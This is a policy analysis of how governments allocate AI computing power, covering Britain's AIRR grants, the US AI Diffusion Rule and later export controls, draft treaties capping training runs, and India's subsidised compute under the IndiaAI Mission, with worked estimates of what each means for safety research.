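AIRR offers grants of several sizes. For each size, the table shows how many chips would have to run non-stop for the whole period to use up the grant, and how many times the grant could fully train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The second figure is based on the 32 days that Khandelwal and colleagues measured for one training run on eight H100s.

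| Route | Intended for | GPU-hours per project | Chips running non-stop | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users, tests of code | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | 5 | 1 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in 3 months | 9 | 3 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 in 6 months | 11 to 34 | 8 to 24 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 over a year | 8 to 227 |

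The open access call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year and enough for five grants of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. The grants provided computing time but no money. Academic project leaders had to be lecturers or more senior. Companies could also apply, but had to cover part of their project's costs. The free computing could make up at most 70% of the project's total cost for a small company doing early research, and at most 45% for one closer to a finished product.

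According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, applicants for computing time review each other's proposals. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from a different pool, so that a harsh score cannot help their own chances. Anyone who misses the review deadline is automatically rejected. The proposals are then sorted into three tiers. Top-tier proposals receive time first, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough for all of them. Middle-tier proposals may then receive time by lottery until it runs out. Officials from the science ministry and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, make the final decision.

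A lottery among good proposals has advantages when reviewers can't reliably tell which are best. It also gives officials less room to favour particular laboratories, which they might otherwise do when a government allocates computing power. The government may still pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

Reviewers look for ambitious projects that fit the call's priority areas, teams that have used GPUs before and can show that the work needs more of them, and a plan for ethical and responsible research. The priority areas are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology, and they do not include AI safety. The ethics criterion concerns how a team conducts its project, so a study of materials can meet it as easily as a study of deceptive AI.

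A safety researcher could still apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. But the reviewers would be other applicants, most of them probably working on subjects such as proteins or plasmas, and they must first judge how well the proposal fits the priorities. An earlier UK government call offering grants of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours was also for AI in science.

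*Future of compute review*, a submission to an earlier government inquiry, urged the UK to increase academic computing, especially for work on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security. The official notice for AIRR's evaluation contract lists safer AI among the programme's policy objectives (Contracts Finder, 2025), but the largest call for projects did not include safety. The Alignment Project offers cloud credits as an alternative for British safety researchers, but that fund is closed to applications.

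The experience criterion could also favour groups that already have good access to computing. AIRR partly makes up for this with its Gateway route, where newcomers can build a record. For Innovator grants, UKRI expected applicants to have used one of the smaller awards first. Otherwise, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full grant until the team had shown that the project was feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This keeps teams from holding time they can't use, but it also rewards them for using GPU-hours quickly.

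### What the evaluation found

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage by London Economics, a consultancy. Salmon (2026) summarises it in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects. The vast majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. London Economics was also impressed by how quickly the two machines were set up.

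The usage figures are good evidence that AIRR reaches well beyond a few elite universities. The survey answers are weaker evidence of its effects, because people who get free computing have reason to speak well of it, and some of them would have managed with other machines. A companion report's central estimate is that the UK's public spending on AI computing returns six pounds in economic benefits for every pound spent, but this is not a good measure of scientific value, let alone of safety. None of the results that Salmon describes deals with the objective of safer AI.

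AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period London Economics studied, but showed signs of strain by the end. One cause is Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives start-ups computing time as well as investment. *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar article by an employee of a company that sells computing, reports that the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much if it did nothing else. Applicants may well ask for more than they need because the time is free, but supplying even half that amount would leave little for universities.

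A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated demand across the whole country, and its figures need care. Salmon reports current demand of 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Dividing the current figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives:

33 to 40 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running all year

That is at least double Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and about a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At 1,450 watts per H100, the chips would need 5.5 to 6.6 gigawatts of IT power. British people use chips in other countries whenever they use a chatbot, but that use can hardly account for so much.

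The published total of 33 billion GPU-hours is also hard to reconcile with Technopolis's finding that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. 15% of that total would be 5 billion GPU-hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce. If Isambard-AI's 47.7 million GPU-hours made up the whole 15%, national demand would be only about 320 million GPU-hours, or what some 36,000 H100s could supply in a year. This estimate is rough because there are other national machines and the 15% may not be a share of GPU-hours, but the published total is probably either far too high or a count of something else.

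The forecast growth rate may be more reliable than the total, if Technopolis used the same units throughout. Demand would grow about thirtyfold by 2031, roughly doubling every year, which is slightly faster than AIRR's planned growth. But the forecast draws on Technopolis and London Economics' survey, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, and Technopolis notes that users of national facilities were probably overrepresented among respondents.

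### Does the money end up with the dominant suppliers?

A few large companies supply most of the hardware in these programmes. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries for *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They warn that public compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI, a problem they call "value capture". A government that buys machines, as the UK does, may entrench the leading chipmakers, while one that gives researchers vouchers for commercial clouds may simply subsidise the cloud companies.

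AIRR's industrial partners are AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. At about $30,000 per H100, the price Khandelwal and colleagues give, Isambard-AI's chips alone would cost $163 million. The government may have paid less, but a good part of the first £250 million probably went to Nvidia. Isambard-AI holds about 0.03% of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia would dominate the market just as much without this order, and the UK has little power to change the market through its purchases. Buying from Intel and AMD as well makes the UK somewhat less dependent on one supplier.

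NAIRR is different because companies donate resources to it instead of selling them. The companies' gain is harder to price. Students learn to use the donor's tools, laboratories write code for its chips, and some of these users will become paying customers.

Davies and Vipra consider AI-focused programmes such as AIRR and NAIRR a suitable way to support AI research, including safety research. They want governments to protect their plans from industry lobbying, treat purchases as part of a wider industrial policy, consider attaching conditions to access, and ask both suppliers and users for environmental commitments.

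NAIRR already requires open results, and AIRR requires that projects take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. These conditions don't prevent a start-up from training a model on public machines and later selling itself to a large foreign company. A government could ask for a share of the profits, an open licence or a period of public access to the model. It could also require anyone who trains a large model with public computing power to let outside evaluators test the model. But each extra condition will put off some applicants, and the companies with the most valuable ideas can most easily afford computing power elsewhere.

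California and the European Union have chosen other designs. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, whose purpose includes safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. But the law only calls for a plan and does not itself pay for any machines. The EU's AI factories build on a network of shared supercomputers that dates from 2018. They offer computing time and technical help to start-ups and smaller companies, and research groups can also apply. Their main aim is to make European industry more competitive.

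### How much computing is enough

A government might reasonably answer complaints about the size of these programmes by saying that most research needs little computing power. Hao and colleagues found that the median paper on foundation models used four GPUs, and AIRR's smallest grant provides about that many for three months. A team at the University of Manchester retrained an existing weather model to map air pollution across the UK. The work took two days on a machine with eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

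The same collection describes a project that took more than half a million GPU-hours, over a thousand times as much. Its researchers are studying how far language models generalise from their training data and how far they memorise it. This question matters for safety too, because a model that has memorised the right answers to a test may behave differently when given something new. To answer it, the researchers have to train models under controlled conditions, which takes far more computing than adapting one that is already trained.

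Small grants suit safety research on existing open-weight models better than studies of how a dangerous tendency develops during training. Training five versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model for comparison takes about 14,400 GPU-hours on H100s, based on Khandelwal and colleagues' timings. That is more than a Gateway grant allows, but less than a third of the smallest grant in the open access call. Even at AIRR's present size, the government could support 27 such experiments by reserving 5% of the call's 8 million GPU-hours for safety research.

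## US export rules and proposed international limits on AI chips

Governments can also allocate computing power by restricting chip exports. When chips are scarce, manufacturers usually sell the chips that one country may not buy to other customers, so an export ban redistributes chips much as a grant does. The United States has more power to do this than any other country because its export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration set quotas on exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the quotas that May, two days before companies had to comply.

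Nobody can measure what the quotas would have done, but the plan is unusually detailed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as dictating who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could use them.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers in eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, generally needed no licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained under existing strict controls. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were placed in a middle group with a cap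 on the chips they could import.

The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for each country from 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this gives:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Cap in H100s = 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the same figure of roughly 50,000. That many H100s need about 72 MW of IT power, less than the data centre in the earlier worked example. A country buying Nvidia's faster GB200 GPUs would have reached the cap with fewer than 20,000 of them.

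A country could still end up with far more chips than this, because several routes bypassed the national total.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Counts towards the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 99,800 | Yes |
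| National validated end user | Per company and country: 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company | No |

A validated end user was a data centre owner that had passed an American security review. Companies from almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for national status, but only those headquartered in the United States or the eighteen allies could apply for universal status. American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

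With universal status, Google could have put 350,000 of its roughly 5 million H100e in a single middle-group country, seven times what all the unvalidated buyers there could import under ordinary licences. The rule therefore restricted who owned the chips in a country much more tightly than the number of chips there. A government that wanted cheap AI services might not have minded, but one that wanted to control its own computing power had to get its companies through a US review or sign an agreement with the US government.

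Developers also needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though not those of published models.

### What the rule was meant to achieve

The main aim of the US export rules was to protect national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that hostile governments or terrorists could use advanced models to develop weapons, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. It also feared that chips sold to other countries might end up in China.

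There was also a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, add leverage as a third purpose. Governments in the middle group could earn a higher cap by aligning their export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

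The bureau also cited safety in the rule as a reason for delay. It set the limits for national validated end users about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It argued that releasing the technology in stages would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

A year's delay only improves safety if somebody uses it for safety work, which the quotas didn't ensure. The conditions for validated companies covered cybersecurity, staff, ownership and supply chains, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company could meet them all and still test its models badly. The quotas also didn't slow down developers in the United States, where the most capable models were being trained.

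The rule would have done little harm to safety researchers in the middle group of countries, though. A laboratory could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for about 15 million GPU-hours a year, or nearly twice what Britain's AIRR offered in its largest open call. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $51 million, so a university in Warsaw or São Paulo would have run out of money long before reaching that limit. The bureau also exempted published weights, partly because small independent groups use them to study whether models are safe.

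### Objections and replies

Governments in the middle group objected to how Washington had classified countries. The list of favoured allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two senior European Commission members replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. India and Israel also complained. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned of a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that the plan would backfire.

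The cap also did not vary with population. India, with about 1.45 billion people, had the same basic quota as Switzerland, with about 9 million, or 34 H100s per million Indians and over 5,500 per million Swiss. Small countries would probably never have filled their quotas, while India was likely to reach its cap quickly.

Chip makers objected that the rule would cost them sales. Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia's head of government affairs, who called it "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Nvidia had a financial interest in opposing the rule, since it earned more from chips sold abroad than at home. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against it, according to Fortune (2025). The objection still has merit, because if American suppliers can't fill foreign orders, buyers have more reason to help Chinese chip makers grow, although Huawei's small output made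 that a distant prospect in 2025.

Defenders replied that the rule left most trade alone, because the overwhelming majority of orders fell below the 1,700-chip limit. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it. Like Nvidia, Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because limits on large foreign clusters would also have held back its potential competitors. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, wanted to keep cap-like limits for countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to make it easy to export small quantities everywhere else.

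Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy defend the basic structure but would have changed many details. They would have moved Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU into the favoured group, raised India's cap, and told other countries plainly that they could earn promotion. They also wanted to cut the licence-free limit to about 300 H100s a year and then double it annually for three years. This would have left room for most academic work, since 300 H100s could provide 2.6 million GPU-hours a year, almost twice AIRR's largest single grant.

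These changes address the complaint that the rule sorted countries badly, but not the complaint that one government did the sorting. Countries in the middle group could not vote on the cap or appeal to anyone outside the US government, and the bureau had not said what their quotas would be after 2027.

### What replaced the rule

The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, and it promised a replacement (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). No new system of worldwide quotas followed. By December 2026, American policy consisted of separate rules for China, some other countries and rented computing power, along with deals between governments.

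The largest change concerned China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began to judge each application separately. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
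- China may receive no more than half as many as American customers buy.
- The seller must certify that there are enough chips for the American market.
- Chinese buyers must show adequate security and may not put the chips to military use.
- The US government receives a 25% fee.

The conditions on security and military use protect the United States against some kinds of misuse. The two supply conditions explicitly give American buyers priority. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that Chinese developers train, since the laboratory tests only the chips. The fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

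It is uncertain how many chips have reached China under this policy. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The companies had asked for 3.4 million. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, and AMD's chip is somewhat faster, so the approvals amount to more than seventeen times the old national cap. The approved chips would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, and HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that the head of the bureau told Congress in July that very few chips had been delivered.

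In November 2026 the government tightened other rules. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Existing data centres above that limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they could end up in China, though it exempts many sales to American companies there.

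This is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in May 2025. They expected that without a general framework, smuggling would shift from one region to another and force the government to keep issuing new controls. They named Latin America as a possible next location, and Brazil is now on the list. The new rule also lets officials add countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Buyers in those countries no longer face a fixed quota, but because licensing is now case by case, they also can't look up how many chips they may expect.

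The rule on rented computing may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise cloud companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority to regulate that service. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip exports to China. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. They concern who may authorise access and contain little about AI safety.

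Governments have also made deals directly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, models and applications from groups of American companies. Each package must include measures to protect the models and systems from attack.

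Deals can set stricter conditions than a general rule, but they take up a lot of officials' time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that the Biden administration needed months to help broker a single agreement between Microsoft and G42. Countries with less money or strategic importance than the Gulf states may wait much longer, or have little to offer.

### Proposals for an international register

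American export rules don't stop American companies from training ever larger models. Some people think the most capable systems would be dangerous no matter who built them, so they have proposed limits that would bind both the United States and China.

Sastry and colleagues describe one of the mildest proposals, an international register of advanced AI chips to which manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer. The register would cover chips by type, regardless of the size of the training run, and would exclude ordinary consumer hardware. It would show governments where large amounts of computing power are, which they need to know before they can enforce any stronger agreement, but it would not by itself restrict what anyone does.

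Sastry and colleagues also consider giving several parties joint control over large training runs, so that a run could start only if enough of them agreed. Gomes's plan for verifiable chip records would also depend on an international body. Safety researchers using small clusters would be largely unaffected if the body exempted small-scale computing, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. Researchers who needed a very large run would have to ask permission, unless the agreement gave them a faster route.

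The effect on poorer countries would depend largely on who gives consent. A body in which only the main chip-producing countries could vote would turn their current informal control into a legal right. If countries with few chips could also vote, they could gain a say over AI, though this would not increase their supply of chips.

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes much further, proposing that a single international institution be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the institution's work fairly. Work on specialised AI could continue outside it. The institution would own all the largest computing clusters, and nobody outside could easily check its decisions by building a rival system. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded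 to agree to the ban.

### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most specific treaty draft. The institute has long argued that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would, through a technical body, track chips and check how their owners used them.

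The two thresholds fit together. At theoretical peak speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need this long to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about one year

Training is slower in practice, so an unmonitored cluster would probably need two years or more. The ban is very strict, starting at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

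Most academic safety research would still fit under it. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 6.9-billion-parameter version took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 operations

That is just inside the monitored range and about one-eightieth of the banned level. The 2.8-billion-parameter version, at 5 × 10^21, would fall below both thresholds. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, and the draft lets the technical body make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical AI.

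The draft treaty's ban on dangerous research could be harder to enforce than its limit on training. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to decide which projects to forbid, but safety and capability research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, contributed to both. Without the research ban, the treaty would be easier to enforce but less effective over time.

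### Would limits fix today's inequalities in place?

The best argument for a treaty is that it could delay AI development without giving a rival the lead. If one company stops training, its competitors can continue, and a country that restricts only its own companies has the same problem. A limit on everyone avoids this if the parties can verify compliance, which the concentrated chip supply chain would make easier. If the dangers are as great as Scher and colleagues believe, even a delay with serious drawbacks would be justified.

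Many objections to a treaty come from the same strictness. If the dangers are smaller than feared, the world would give up medical and economic benefits for little gain. Inspectors would need access to commercially and militarily sensitive sites, and a government could use safety as an excuse to spy on competitors or shut them down. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. If only some countries joined, they would still need export controls against the rest, which would bring back many of the disputes that the Diffusion Rule caused.

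A cap on training would treat countries more equally than the Diffusion Rule did, because it would apply equally to OpenAI and a start-up in Nairobi. But companies that have already trained larger models could keep using them, while others could not legally train models as large. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness. It recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967, and other members have resented this for decades.

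A cap on the number of chips would raise the issue more directly, because someone would have to decide how to divide them. Suppose a treaty froze the world's stock at the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If every owner kept its present share, five American companies would hold about 14 million. An equal split among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about 104,000, so Malta would get as many as India despite its far smaller population. A split by population would give India about 3.5 million and the United States about 830,000, which the United States would almost certainly reject.

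Negotiators could soften the choice by letting countries sell allowances they don't use, so that poor countries could earn money from their share. They could also give every member access to existing models, and make the limits expire unless members voted to renew them. An expiry date would matter most to countries that are behind, since limits meant to be temporary could otherwise keep them behind permanently. But it would also weaken the treaty's protection if the dangers remained when the limits expired.

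## Subsidised computing in India and proposals for international pools

Countries with few AI chips can try to get computing power without waiting for a treaty. India pays part of the cost when researchers and companies rent chips from private Indian suppliers. The United Nations and African governments have proposed funds that would pay for computing in many countries.

### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies computing time

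India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion at the early-2025 rate of ₹86 to the dollar). Computing accounts for 44% of this budget, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The rest pays for Indian AI models, datasets, training, start-ups and a small safety programme.

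The government invites cloud companies to bid for a place on an approved list instead of buying most of the chips itself. Indian officials call this process empanelment. Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the rate at which approved companies offer that chip. In the first round 19 companies bid and 10 qualified, according to a government reply in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025). They proposed 18,693 GPUs at an average of ₹115.85 an hour, which the government said was 42% below market prices.

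IndiaAI, the agency that runs the Mission for the electronics ministry, then decides who may use the chips. Universities, start-ups, small companies, students and government bodies can apply. The government pays 40% of an approved user's bill, according to its later reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025). Companies building large Indian models get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that the government covers all their computing costs.

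By June 2026 suppliers had "onboarded" more than 45,000 GPUs, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The original target was 10,000. If each of the 45,000 counted as one H100, they would make up about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But onboarding a GPU only means undertaking to supply it. In mid-2025 suppliers had committed about 34,000 GPUs but had installed roughly 17,300, and two of the first ten companies had yet to deploy any, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

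### What the subsidy is worth to one project

Indian officials most often quote a price of ₹65 per GPU-hour, an average across many types of chip. veda.ng, a personal website that compiles the Mission's public records, points out that this is close to the price of basic chips. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153, and a user who receives the 40% subsidy pays about ₹92. The government gave parliament the same ₹92 figure in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times (2025).

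A university group that needs 100 H100s for 30 days would need 72,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model more than eleven times, based on the timings Khandelwal and colleagues measured.

| Price | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 72,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised Indian price | ₹92 ($1.07) | $77,000 |
| Lowest Indian bid, without the subsidy | ₹153 ($1.78) | $128,000 |
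| Commercial price abroad, early 2025 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $180,000 to $216,000 |
| The same range after a 30% rise | $3.25 to $3.90 | $234,000 to $281,000 |

India's technology minister used the early-2025 range, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The minister was promoting the scheme and so had a reason to choose a high figure, and large customers often pay less. The last row adds the rise that Epoch AI reported by May 2026. It is only a rough guess at the current price, because prices may have fallen before they rose.

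The subsidy saves this group about $51,000. Competitive bidding saves it at least as much, since even the unsubsidised Indian price is $52,000 below the cheapest commercial figure in the table. But the group must still pay $77,000, which is a lot for a university department. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget at all, so a 40% discount would not have helped them much. Britain's AIRR gives academics free computing time.

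### Who received the time

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average of about 39,000 GPU-hours per project is somewhat less than the smallest grant in AIRR's open call. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* gives a breakdown of the first 190 projects, from March.

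| Type of user | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 78 | 41% |
| Start-ups and small companies | 76 | 40% |
| Academics, early-stage researchers and students | 36 | 19% |

These totals almost certainly leave out the largest grants. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. IndiaAI's web page *Number of Our Users* put the subsidies it had allocated by May 2026 at ₹13.3 billion. Even if the government had paid the full ₹153 an hour for H100s, that would have bought 87 million GPU-hours.

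Most of the computing seems to have gone to a few companies building large models. In September 2025, Sarvam and three other start-ups held 8,000 to 9,000 GPUs between them, and an official said there were no other big clusters of use (Aryan, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology*). Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Developers keep the intellectual property in the models they build with the Mission's support, although veda.ng cites press reports that the government may receive a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam.

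It is hard to tell whether any of the 237 projects concern safety. The government sorts them by type of user, and IndiaAI's register has columns for the applicant, the chips, the supplier and the subsidy, but none for the subject of the research. The Mission has a programme called Safe and Trusted AI, which selected eight projects from more than 2,000 responses. The selected projects cover topics such as auditing algorithms, reducing bias in healthcare systems and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The government also plans a national AI safety institute, whose central hub would work with institutions around the country.

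The Safe and Trusted AI programme has a five-year budget of ₹205 million, or 0.2% of the Mission's total. At the subsidised price for H100s, all of it would buy 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 250 chips for one year. In June, Business Standard (2026) reported criticism of first-come, first-served allocation and a proposal to guarantee a baseline share for researchers in safety and Indian languages. Such a share would take very little computing time from other users, because most of the Mission's chips were idle.

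### Why most of the chips stood idle

In early 2026 users were running only 7,418, or 22%, of the 33,099 GPUs that suppliers had committed. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, so about 20,500 had no approved user and another 5,200 were assigned but not in use. The figures come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Reserving 1% of these unused chips for safety researchers would supply as many GPU-hours in a year as the whole Safe and Trusted AI budget could buy, although not all of the chips are H100s.

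Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The gap between committed and assigned chips fits the first two explanations, and the gap between assigned and running chips fits the third. Eligibility rules may also have kept people out. According to veda.ng, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warned in 2025 that these rules would leave the computing underused. The official whom Aryan quotes instead says India has too few research projects large enough to need so many chips. If that is right, quicker approvals would fill only part of the spare capacity.

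The Mission has also spent much less than planned. It spent ₹192 million in its first financial year and ₹2.57 billion in the first nine months of its second, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). Together these come to 2.7% of the five-year budget. The finance ministry then allotted ₹10 billion for 2026–27, half of what the electronics ministry had requested. The electronics ministry said that it had needed time to set up institutions and write guidelines, but that its work had recently sped up. Committee members still wanted to know why the ministry had been slow to obtain the 10,000 GPUs it had promised.

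Low use hurts the suppliers most, because they paid for the chips and earn money only when somebody rents them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that a senior official admitted in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government now plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare computing time worldwide at commercial prices. This would keep the suppliers in business, but chips that India secured for its own researchers could be in use by foreign customers when Indian demand grows.

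For its next 10,000 GPUs, the government intends to buy five years of computing time from suppliers in advance and hand it out as people apply. That moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. If the government bought every hour at the earlier average price, the bill would be:

10,000 × 5 × 8,760 × ₹115.85 ≈ ₹50.7 billion

This is more than the Mission's five-year computing budget of ₹45.6 billion, so the government must be planning to buy only some of the hours, pay less for them or find more money.

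All this computing depends on foreign technology. According to Digital India, the electronics ministry acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Even some of the Mission's own models rely on foreign companies' systems. ZenteiQ, a start-up it supports, trained two models on Google's TPUs. The government has ordered a machine for its own data centre in Delhi and wants 3,000 GPUs under direct state control. Owning them would protect India if a supplier withdrew its service, but the United States could still stop selling it replacements.

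### The United Nations, the New Delhi summit and Africa

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing, data and models. Governments and companies would donate money and other resources, and would choose what to give, as in the American NAIRR. The report also proposed a network of UN-linked centres to provide training, expertise and computing time.

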